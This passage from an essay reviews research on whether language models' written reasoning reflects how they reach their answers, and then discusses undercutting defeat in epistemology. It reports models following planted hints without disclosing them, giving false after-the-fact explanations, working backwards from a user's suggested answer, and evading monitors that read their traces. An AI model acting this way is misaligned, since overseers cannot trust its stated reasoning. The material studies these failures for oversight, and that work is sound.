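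Older accounts of this work give far higher figures. In an early abstract, Arcuschin and colleagues reported 30.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15.8% for R1. They later removed additional ambiguous questions, which they say lowered the range across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Much of what had looked like rationalization may therefore have been a reasonable response to unclear questions.

A leaning towards No is also harder to establish than a planted hint. Changing the order of a question might lead a model to recall different facts, and honest reasoning from different facts could then produce contradictory answers. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. That leaves this explanation open, although Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models picked facts to suit the answer. This explanation can't account for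 the roughly 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed.

The researchers found a related flaw in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which a certain equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer, *n* = 1, was right, but the trace contained no such examination. The researchers conclude that traces are more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for confirming good ones.

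### What the influence shows about the answer

For an overseer who wants to know which drug is safer, whether a hint swayed the model's answer matters more directly than whether the model was honest about it. In Young's experiments, the hinted option was a random choice among the wrong ones, so a model that followed the hint to C would quite possibly have followed it to D. Its answer then depends on which option the hint named, which has nothing to do with the question. That is a reason to doubt the process that produced the answer, even if the model describes that process perfectly.

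R1 often described the influence on its answers. In one, it explained that the professor's emphasis on option D "overrides this inconsistency", and Young reports that it followed the professor on 328 of 498 questions. Disclosing the influence did not make those answers any better, but an overseer who read them would at least have known to look elsewhere. An overseer gets no such warning when the influence is undisclosed. Philosophers have long debated the human version of this problem, in which people discover that an "irrelevant influence", such as their upbringing, shaped their beliefs.

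The doubt remains even if the hint influenced the answer through the written steps, as Zaman and Srivastava found with the professor hint. A model that works backwards from a hint, as Anthropic's researchers have seen Claude do, can produce a very orderly argument.

The doubt has limits, though. Young's models moved to the hinted wrong option in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model, so even with a bad hint in the prompt, they usually didn't give the bad answer. And finding that a model is swayed by professors is weak evidence about its answer to a prompt that doesn't mention one. In the note version of the drug case, the overseer has much stronger evidence than a general finding, because they deleted the note, asked again several times, and got the other answer.

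### When the hint is right

If the head of research is right and B really is safer, the model's answer is correct, but the model reached it the same way it would have reached a wrong one. If the hint was right by luck, the overseer's position is unchanged. On questions with four options, a model that copied randomly placed hints would be right about a quarter of the time, and its correct answers would look just like its wrong ones.

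The answer would deserve more trust if hints in the world tend to be true, or if the model is choosy about which ones it follows. The overseer can investigate the head of research without any help from the model. Choosiness is a fact about the model, and a short calculation shows how much it could be worth. Let *r* be how often the model switches to a hinted answer when the hint is right, and *w* how often it switches when the hint is wrong. When the overseer sees the model switch,

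odds that the hint is right after the switch = odds before × (*r* ÷ *w*).

Suppose the overseer knows about the note and that the model chose A without it, and thinks the two drugs are equally likely to be the safer one. With invented values of *r* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.2, the switch to B raises the odds that B is safer from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. If *r* and *w* are equal, the chance stays at 50%, and the model has only passed on the head of research's opinion in the form of an analysis of the trial.

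The Redwood replication found that models follow right hints more often than wrong ones, but its design makes *r* ÷ *w* hard to estimate. A right hint counts only on a question that the model got wrong without a hint, while a wrong hint counts on nearly every question. So the right hints that counted were on harder questions, where the replication found that models follow wrong hints more readily too. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty rather than an ability to tell right hints from wrong ones. Right hints also counted on few questions, between 14 and 63 per model on the general-knowledge test for all but one of the Claude models.

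In the replication, the models got about 41% of the failed questions right at least once when asked again without a hint, up to five times in total. They might have switched to the right answer on one of these questions anyway, so an overseer who compares one answer with the hint and one without could wrongly conclude that the hint caused the correction.

In the replication, all thirty models mentioned and relied on wrong hints in their traces more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that models could sometimes solve without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points, but it didn't disappear for any model. Young cites a more extreme case from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

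A possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to deal with it in the trace, whereas a correct hint can steer the model towards an argument that holds up without the hint. This would fit a suggestion in *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* that models omit information when mentioning it wouldn't help them reason.

If models generally disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, an omission would count slightly in favour of the answer. Suppose a model that follows a hint discloses it 60% of the time when the hint is wrong and 26% of the time when it is right. The model then omits wrong hints 40% of the time and right ones 74% of the time, so an omission multiplies the odds that the hint is right by about 1.85. An overseer shouldn't rely on this, because whether an omission is a good or a bad sign depends on what the model learned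 to do with hints, which the overseer usually doesn't know. In Anthropic's training experiment, the hints were always wrong, and the models nearly always followed them but hardly ever mentioned them in their traces.

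## Answers settled before or without the written steps

In the early-answer version of the drug case, the model had its answer before it wrote step 1, even though nobody had planted a note. The four steps may have contributed nothing. Experiments suggest this is common, at least on questions that are easy for the model. They also give some evidence on whether such answers are worse than others.

### Cutting the steps short and corrupting them

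Most later tests of this kind are based on those Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces per question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at that point. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

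The accuracy figures explain much of this difference. On the easiest science set, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace, so the trace had almost nothing to add. On the algebra problems, the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But accuracy did not always improve most where the trace changed the most answers. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the trace changed the answer more often than on any set except algebra, yet it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

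For the second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace and let the model continue. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the population has at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered text. It calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%.

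Extra computing time did not explain any gain from writing a trace, since the model was no more accurate with rows of dots in place of the trace than with no trace at all. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, which counts against the idea that its exact wording carries hidden information that the model uses. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the model with 175 billion did. On addition problems, larger models relied on the trace less, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier.

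### The difficulty gradient

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a September 2026 paper by Renee Jia and Di Mu, measures this dependence on difficulty more directly. Jia and Mu started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In mathematics problems they changed a number or an operation. In other questions they inserted false statements, such as one that confidently named a wrong option as the answer. If the model then answered wrongly, they counted the error as carried through.

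Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google. They used grade-school mathematics problems, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They repeated the procedure on a small Llama model from Meta and a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

| | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: errors carried through | Llama: accuracy | Llama: errors carried through | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: errors carried through |
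|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

A wrong step almost never led Gemma to a wrong answer on grade-school problems, but it did in two out of five cases on BIG-Bench Hard. Llama was weaker than Gemma on every set and always followed the corrupted steps more often. The DeepSeek model, however, seldom carried errors through to its answer, even on questions it was bad at. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning had taught it to check its steps.

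Jia and Mu had corrupted numbers in the first row and words in the others, which weakened the comparison, so they also tested the missing combinations. False statements in grade-school problems carried through 6.5% of the time, still far below the other sets. Changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic carried through 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The kind of error still mattered a great deal in the multistep arithmetic, where false statements carried through only 18.6% of the time.

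The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample without seeing the study's own labels, and they put the rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% under the study's labels. Most of the difference came from right answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. The three sets still ranked in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on the grade-school problems. Perhaps the best evidence for the gradient comes from within MMLU, where the format is constant but the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

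That last subject makes it less clear what "load-bearing" means. A question about global facts doesn't require a long calculation, so the model can hardly have needed the trace to work out the answer. More likely, it had no reliable answer and followed a confident false statement that appeared to be part of its own reasoning. A corrupted step can therefore change an answer either because the model needs the calculation or because its answer is uncertain and easily swayed. In the second case, the answer's dependence on the written steps is little reason to trust them.

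### A test that changes what it measures

When a model answers correctly despite a corrupted step, it may have ignored the step (a bypass) or noticed the error and repaired it (a recovery). Jia and Mu could not reliably tell these apart. The bypass share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the instructions they gave an automatic judge, although the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied this by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the 511 at the start of the second step to 611. If the model uses the written number, it should give 641 as the result of that step.

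The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over the tested steps. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time. Otherwise it gave the original sum, so it evidently had another source for the answer.

They then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3% the model openly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it followed the error to a wrong sum. The rest look more like rationalization. In 10.0%, the model added a step that made the error look deliberate. In one case, the trace added 500 to 252 when it should have added 100, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct total, 427. In the remaining 13.3%, it carried on from the error but still gave the right sum.

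Without interference, the model may well use the step as written, so the steps were not necessarily mostly for show. Kang and colleagues also made the change inside the network, layer by layer, instead of in the text. For the step they studied most closely, changing the middle layers usually produced the altered result, while changing the earliest layers usually did not. They infer that the model checks the numbers in its early layers and, if something is off, gets the answer another way.

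A corruption test can therefore show that the model was able to reach its answer without a certain step. Gemma's 3.9% on grade-school problems can't establish whether the model actually did so in the original trace.

### Reading the answer before the trace ends

Another approach leaves the trace unchanged and tries to determine what the model would answer at each point in it. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on DeepSeek's R1 and the larger GPT-OSS model, using questions from MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science set.

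- A small classifier predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. It has to combine activity from many points, since classifiers that looked at a single point did little better than chance.
- The researchers cut off the trace and make the model answer immediately, much as Lanham and colleagues did.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace so far and names the answer it points to, or replies that there isn't one yet.

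If the first two methods find the answer long before the third, the model has settled on an answer before writing it down. The researchers summarized this as the difference between how fast the classifier's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means they rose at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

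One MMLU question asked what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The classifier was more than 90% confident of R1's answer from the first step. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the classifier's confidence stayed at that level. On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the classifier's confidence was 90% or higher from the first step to the last.

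R1 can still change its answer after a high reading partway through, though. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, it first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the classifier's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ and changed its answer, and the classifier's reading changed too. Across R1's MMLU traces, remarks that signalled reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realization were about twice as frequent per step in traces where the reading was not high throughout. A remark such as "Wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent link between when such remarks appeared and when the reading changed.

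For an overseer, the most useful result is that stopping the trace early barely reduces accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the classifier was 95% confident and took the classifier's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and cut the text by 68%. On the science questions, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and cut the text by half. Scalena and colleagues, who tracked the probability of each answer from step to step, could shorten traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. So on these questions, the answer a model settles on early is nearly as likely to be right as its final answer, as one would expect if the two are usually the same.

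### How often the timing disagrees

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a different method, the *logit lens*, on nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activity into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, giving a rough view of what the model would output if it stopped there. At the end of each step, the researchers checked whether the correct answer's probability had passed 30% and whether the text included that answer yet.

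On average, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping kinds. The largest, at 58.0% of detected cases, was steps written after the internal reading had already stabilized. Because the reading follows the correct answer, it isn't suited to catching models that settle early on a wrong one, the cases an overseer most needs to know about.

Steps written after an answer is fixed cannot have produced it, but they could still be useful checks on it. Some of the tests by Li and colleagues count against this. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a step written after the answer was fixed gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

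The agreement varied far more between sets of problems than between models. On GPQA-Diamond, it was between about 70% and 81% for every model, which fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that traces on those questions contribute more to the answer. On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, it never exceeded 37%. Yet a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model with low agreement on ProsQA solved 98.3% of the problems, so anyone who rejected its answers because the trace misreported when it had reached them would have rejected almost only correct answers.

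ProsQA results also suggest that a trace with poor timing can still be useful. For five of the nine models, Li and colleagues compared accuracy with and without a trace, and found that traces tended to help more where the timing agreed less. The association was moderate, depended heavily on ProsQA, and disappeared under a second statistical test. Still, a trace could help despite poor timing if its first few steps settle the answer and the rest add nothing.

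### A right sum with a wrong explanation

None of these methods shows how a model reached an answer that it didn't get from the trace. To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of parts that people can interpret. They used the copy to diagram which parts influenced which, then tested the diagrams by suppressing the corresponding activity in the real model.

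The example of 36 + 59 comes from this study. Claude used two paths to add the numbers. One estimated the total as "near 92". The other found the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got this answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers also examined how Claude did the sum in that conversation, and found the same two paths and no sign of carrying.

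The explanation is false, but the model reached the right answer by a general method rather than by luck. The method differs from the one people learn at school. The part that combines a 6 with a 9 also turned up in many other places, including a table of astronomical measurements and a citation where the model had to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the explanation doesn't match the method because the model learned to add by getting sums right, but learned to explain addition through a separate process, by imitating explanations in its training text.

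In a second case, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't compute such a cosine directly. The user said in the prompt that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the diagram indicates that it got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the activity for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

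The researchers then varied the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Claude consistently produced steps that led to whichever number the user suggested. When they did the same with the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct answer, with some second-guessing.

The model gave false accounts of how it reached both the sum and the cosine answer. It based the sum on the numbers in the question and the cosine answer on what the user had said. An overseer who knew only that both accounts were false could not tell which answer to trust.

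Models can also do several steps of sound reasoning without writing any of them. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain under the right ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances". The patient's symptoms had activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Claude named preeclampsia in the explanation it wrote after its answer, so the explanation was accurate on this point even though it came too late to have caused the answer.

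These cases are all selected successes of a method that gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They show that good answers can come with false explanations, but not how often this happens.

### Work too long to do silently

A model can do only so much without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a trace. "Serial" means that each operation needs the result of the one before, so the network can't do them at the same time. The paper gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. Any chain of dependent operations longer than the bound has to pass through the written text.

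The theoretical paper *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) covers the opposite case. If a model can do a task in a single pass, such as sorting a message into a category or extracting a name from a document, erasing the trace doesn't hurt its performance. The paper also explains that dots are a poor substitute for written steps because they let the model do more things in parallel but don't let it build one result on another.

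Experiments support this too. METR and, separately, Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that models write out their reasoning when a computation is too hard to do without writing it down. Emmons and colleagues also reported that when a model needs its chain of thought for a task, it struggles to evade a monitor that reads it. In the later experiment with hints hidden inside puzzles, models tended to work through the puzzle in writing, which is consistent with both reports.

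This evidence is compatible with the finding that traces are often decorative, because the two concern different kinds of question. A model that must write out a forty-step calculation will include most of it in the trace, but it can notice that sixty is more than thirty before it writes anything, so what it then writes can vary without affecting the answer. How hard people find a question is a poor guide to whether a model needs written steps, since a question may be hard only because it depends on an obscure fact, which writing out steps cannot supply. Even when a model has to write out a long calculation, only some of its reasoning is certain to be in the text. It could write every line of the arithmetic and still omit why it chose to calculate that quantity.

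### Decorative steps and correct answers

A model's written steps tend not to affect its answer when the task is easy for the model, and these are also the tasks it most often gets right. Finding that the steps did not affect an answer can therefore be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Suppose that half of the questions an overseer sends to a model are easy for it and half are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 60% of the hard ones, and its steps are decorative on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. (All of these values are invented.) Before learning anything about the trace, the overseer should put the chance of a right answer at 77.5%. Suppose also that, among questions of equal difficulty, decorative and load-bearing traces go with right answers equally often. Then the news that the steps were decorative makes it more likely that the question was an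 easy one:

chance that the question was easy = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

chance of a right answer ≈ 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.60 ≈ 0.84

The overseer's confidence goes up, from 77.5% to about 84%, on learning that the stated reasoning did nothing.

This depends on the overseer not knowing how hard the question was. If they already know that it was hard for the model, learning the same thing leaves their estimate at 60%. It may even lower the estimate, because the assumption about equal difficulty is least safe for hard questions. On a question that requires a long calculation, decorative steps could mean that the model never did the calculation and guessed. Claude's cosine is an example, and so is any answer that the model took from a hint. Jia and Mu's experiments can't show how common this is, because they discarded every question the model had got wrong at the start.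 Other studies directly measured how often answers with unfaithful reasoning are correct.

How much a model relies on its written steps also depends on its ability, as well as on the task. Gemma-2-9B relied on them in BIG-Bench Hard because those problems were near the limit of its ability. A much stronger model would presumably find many of them easy and rely on the steps less, as Gemma did with grade-school arithmetic, though Jia and Mu tested no model that large. Boppana and colleagues did find that, among R1 and its smaller relatives, the largest model's MMLU answers were readable earliest.

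In the early-answer version of the drug case, whether the early answer is a concern depends largely on what made the question difficult. If the model only had to compare sixty serious side effects with thirty, it could easily have done that while processing the prompt, and the early answer is not a concern. But more patients on B stopped treatment early, and the model also had to judge how much that should count. It addressed this in step 4, after it had settled on B. It may have weighed the point silently beforehand, as it seems to have done with the pregnant patient's symptoms, or it may never have weighed it.

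## Undercutting defeat in epistemology

Learning that a model chose drug B before it wrote its four steps may remove a reason to believe that B is safer, but it is not evidence that drug A is safer. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, philosophers call this undercutting defeat. They had studied it for decades before language models could answer questions about drugs, and their standard example is about the colour of a wall.

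A visitor sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. Then a guide says that red lamps are shining on it. A white wall would look red under those lamps too, so the look of the wall is no longer a good reason to think it is red. The lamps aren't evidence that the wall is white, though, since red lamps can also shine on red walls. The guide's remark is an *undercutting defeater*, because it weakens only the link between how the wall looks and what colour it is. If the guide had said that the painters used white paint, that would have been a *rebutting defeater*, which is evidence that the conclusion is false.

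The distinction comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who also built it into OSCAR, a computer program that draws provisional conclusions and withdraws them when it encounters a defeater. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, Pollock describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to believe that the premise "does not guarantee" the conclusion.

McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives the full definitions from a 1999 book by Pollock and Joseph Cruz. They treat reasons as mental states, such as beliefs and experiences:

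- A state M is a reason to believe Q if a person could become justified in believing Q by basing the belief on M.
- A second state is a defeater for that reason if the two states together are not a reason to believe Q.
- The defeater is rebutting if it is a reason to believe that Q is false.
- The defeater is undercutting if it is a reason to doubt or deny a certain connection. When M is a belief in some premise P, the connection is that P would not be true unless Q were true. When M is an experience, the connection is that the person would not be having the experience unless Q were true.

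"Guarantee" is a strong word for this connection, because a reason can be good without being conclusive. McGrath thinks this matters little, since a typical undercutter is a reason to deny that the original reason gives even strong support. The visitor who hears about the lamps, for example, has reason to deny that the look of the wall is even strong evidence.

Defeat can also be partial. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, calls defeat *categorical* when it makes a justified belief unjustified, and *graded* when it leaves the belief justified but less so.

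### Undercutting in numbers

Probabilities make it possible to say how much a defeater takes away. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E arrives, and P(H | E) its probability given E. The evidence supports H if P(H | E) is higher than P(H). On a simple account, further information D undercuts that support when

P(H | E and D) < P(H | E), although P(H | D) is not lower than P(H).

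A hypothetical building has 1,000 walls, 200 red and 800 white. Red lamps shine on 50 of the walls, 10 red and 40 white, and make all 50 look red. The other walls look their true colour. The visitor stands in front of one wall, chosen at random.

| What the visitor knows about the wall | Walls that fit | Chance that it is red |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 red, 800 white | 20% |
| It is under a red lamp | 10 red, 40 white | 20% |
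| It looks red | 200 red, 40 white | 83% |
| It looks red and is under a red lamp | 10 red, 40 white | 20% |

The lamp alone doesn't change the chance that the wall is red, but it cancels everything the visitor had gained from looking.

A rebutting defeater, by contrast, lowers the chance that the wall is red whether or not the visitor has looked at it. Suppose a painter who is right about nine walls in ten, whatever their colour, says that this one is white. The chance of red falls from 20% to about 3% if the visitor hasn't looked yet, and from 83% to about 36% if the visitor has looked and the wall looks red.

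The visitor who learns about the lamp ends up 20% confident that the wall is red only because red walls are rare in this building. If 900 of the 1,000 walls were red, and lamps still shone on one in twenty walls of each colour, learning about the lamp would leave the visitor 90% confident. Undercutting removes the support that one ground gave a belief, but the person keeps any other reasons for it, and those may be strong.

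In a case of partial defeat, the visitor learns only that the wall is in a room of twenty walls, half of them under red lamps. If the room has the usual mix of colours, four of its walls are red and sixteen are white, and eight of the white ones look red because of the lamps. The chance that a red-looking wall is red is then four in twelve, or 33%. Looking red is still evidence that the wall is red, but much weaker evidence than before.

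### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula excludes any D that lowers the probability of H by itself, and some undercutters do that. DiPaolo describes a viewer who knows that a certain wall is red only if no red light is shining on it. For this viewer, news of a red light both undercuts and rebuts. Something similar would happen in the building if only two of the fifty lamps were over red walls. A lamp would then be evidence of a white wall, lowering the chance of red from 20% to 4%. The formula would not count it as an undercutter, even though the look of the wall would be as useless as before.

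A better approach is to measure how strongly E supports H and then see whether D reduces that strength. One common measure is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the original building, every red wall looks red and so do 5% of the white ones, so the look of a wall has a strength of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Under a lamp, all walls look red, and the strength falls to 1, which means no support at all. (There are other measures, and they can disagree about how much a defeater has undercut.)

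This approach also handles a defeater that supplies a new reason while it removes the old one. Suppose 45 of the 50 lamps were over red walls. Then about 98% of all red-looking walls would be red, and 90% of the red-looking walls under lamps would be. Confidence hardly drops, but it now rests entirely on where the lamps are. Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, report that Jake Chandler calls such information a *justifying defeater*. Such defeaters are a problem for Pollock's general definition, which says that a reason and its defeater cannot together be a reason to believe the conclusion.

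Sometimes the support disappears because a second piece of evidence makes the first redundant. A newspaper report is good evidence of an election result, but it adds nothing for a reader who has already seen the agency story that the newspaper copied, even though the newspaper is as reliable as before.

In other cases the support reverses. Suppose two electric heaters share a circuit, and running both will blow the fuse. News that one heater is on is evidence that the room will be warm tonight. But for someone who already knows that the other is on, the same news is evidence that the room will be cold.

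Rebutting defeaters may also undercut. Moretti and Piazza credit James Pryor with observing that someone who gets strong evidence against a conclusion has to explain why the original evidence was misleading, and the best explanation will often be that it was unreliable. For example, fifty of the 240 walls that look red are under lamps, so a visitor who sees a red-looking wall should put the chance of a lamp at 21%. When the painter says that the wall is white, this chance rises to 66%.

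### Restored grounds and independent grounds

A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's example, an object called Fred first looks red to an observer. Someone then tells the observer that the observer's glasses are tinted blue, and later Fred looks blue. This change in appearance would normally be a reason to think that Fred had changed colour. The glasses undercut that reason, so the observer should go back to believing that Fred is red.

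OSCAR handles such cases by labelling every argument "defeated" or "undefeated". An argument is defeated if some undefeated argument defeats one of its steps, and undefeated if all the arguments against it are defeated. When two arguments defeat each other, there are two consistent ways to assign the labels, and each leaves a different argument undefeated. Pollock counts a belief as justified only if its argument is undefeated under every consistent assignment, so neither belief is justified in this case.

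The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells a well-known case in which a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin John was at the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. A witness who hears only the mother's story should stop believing that Tom took the book, although the belief is true. If the witness then learns that she lied, the belief is justified again. Facts that the witness hasn't heard may affect whether the belief counts as knowledge, but they don't restore its justification.

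New evidence can also justify a conclusion while the original evidence for it stays undercut. In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon describes a pollster who asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote. 87% say Republican, so the pollster infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote that way. The pollster then discovers that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. The poll is no longer a reason to believe the 87% figure, though the discovery isn't evidence that the figure is wrong. If further sound polling gives the same figure, the pollster should believe it again, while still denying that the first respondents answered as they did because of how Texans will vote.

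The second ground has to be independent of whatever went wrong with the first. Suppose our visitor knows about the red lamp, and the painter says that the wall is red. The lamp doesn't affect the painter's memory, so the visitor can put the chance of red at 69%. A second visitor who looked at the wall under the same lamp and called it red would add nothing, even if honest and sharp-eyed.

### Does the believer have to know what the belief is based on?

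Sturgeon argues that Pollock's theory of undercutting is mistaken. In his best-known example, a milk taster tries some milk and judges that it is fine. This judgement depends more on smell than on taste, but the taster believes smell plays no part in it. Someone trustworthy then says that the taster's nose is blocked and is producing random hallucinations of smell.

By Pollock's definition, this news should undercut the judgement, because it is a reason to deny that the taster would not be having this experience unless the milk were fine. But Sturgeon thinks the taster can rationally keep believing that the milk is fine, because from the taster's point of view the news is about a sense that wasn't involved.

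He concludes that news that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief exactly when the person thinks the belief is based on that source, whether or not it is. Undercutting defeaters, unlike rebutting defeaters, would then work only in combination with a *higher-order* belief (a belief about one's own beliefs).

Sturgeon uses a thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington to explain why, if that is right, the lamp still seems to undercut by itself. Before looking for an alarm, a burglar outside a house thinks that a break-in is unlikely if there is one, since the burglar would probably see it and leave. After looking, the burglar no longer treats the break-in as depending on the alarm, because the alarm has already had whatever influence it was going to have. This change makes sense only if the burglar registers that the new belief about the alarm came from looking. On Sturgeon's view, people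 keep track of where their beliefs come from so routinely that philosophers failed to notice how much depends on it.

McGrath accepts the verdict about the milk, after changing the case so that the taster relies on smell alone. In the original, the taster could reason that the taste was still a good sign. But he doesn't think Sturgeon has described undercutting. Undercutting was supposed to break the link between a conclusion and the person's actual ground, whereas Sturgeon's condition concerns only what the person takes the ground to be. McGrath calls this a third kind of defeat, *higher-order defeat*, in which someone gets a reason to think their belief has an unreliable basis.

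He then defends Pollock's view for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. The coin flips matter even if the pollster has no opinion about the sources of their own beliefs. Drawing a conclusion from a premise is reasonable only if one has no reason to doubt that the premise supports it, and the coin flips are such a reason. McGrath adds that a prediction that actually rests on the poll is undercut even when the pollster sincerely believes, perhaps even with justification, that it rests on other evidence.

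McGrath concedes Sturgeon's point for beliefs that people don't infer. The taster's smell experience led straight to the belief that the milk was fine. The taster didn't infer this from the premise "I am having a certain smell experience," so a doubt about whether that premise supports the conclusion has no inference to undermine. The doubt becomes relevant only if the taster also thinks that the belief comes from smell.

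In Pollock's own example, this means that if the visitor simply sees that the wall is red, without inferring it, the lamp defeats the belief only when combined with a thought about the visitor's own mind. McGrath finds that implausible, since the fact about the lamp concerns the wall's surroundings. He suggests that the visitor instead infers the colour from the fact that the wall looks red. Similarly, he suggests that people who believe what they are told infer it from the speaker's having said it, so news that the speaker was insincere undercuts the belief directly.

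Casullo, in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), defends Pollock more broadly. He denies both that Sturgeon has found a real counterexample to Pollock's account and that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways. In the argument as McGrath reports it, someone has a reason to believe a claim and an equally strong reason to believe its opposite. Sturgeon has to say that the second reason defeats the first even if the person doesn't believe the two are equally strong, because he thinks rebutting works without the help of such a belief. Casullo sees no reason why undercutting shouldn't then work without such help as well.

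The milk taster case seems to be such a reason, though, at least for beliefs that come directly from experience. According to Moretti and Piazza, Casullo also suggests amending Sturgeon's condition. The person would need a justified belief that the source is untrustworthy and some reason to think their own belief is based on that source, but they wouldn't need to have formed an opinion about what their belief is based on.

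Melis (2014), in *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, is closer to Sturgeon. He holds that an undercutter makes people reflect on how they formed a belief, by challenging either its source or the particular process that led to it, whereas a rebutter needn't prompt such reflection. Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, tries to settle the dispute by distinguishing two ways of being irrational, responding badly to one's reasons and holding attitudes that don't fit together. On this account, whether an undercutter needs a higher-order belief depends on which of these is at issue.

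The dispute matters little when people know what their beliefs are based on. If the taster knew that the judgement came from smell, Pollock, Sturgeon and McGrath would all say that the judgement had lost its justification, and would disagree only about how. Their answers differ when people are wrong about their own grounds or have never thought about them.

### Evidence about one's own thinking

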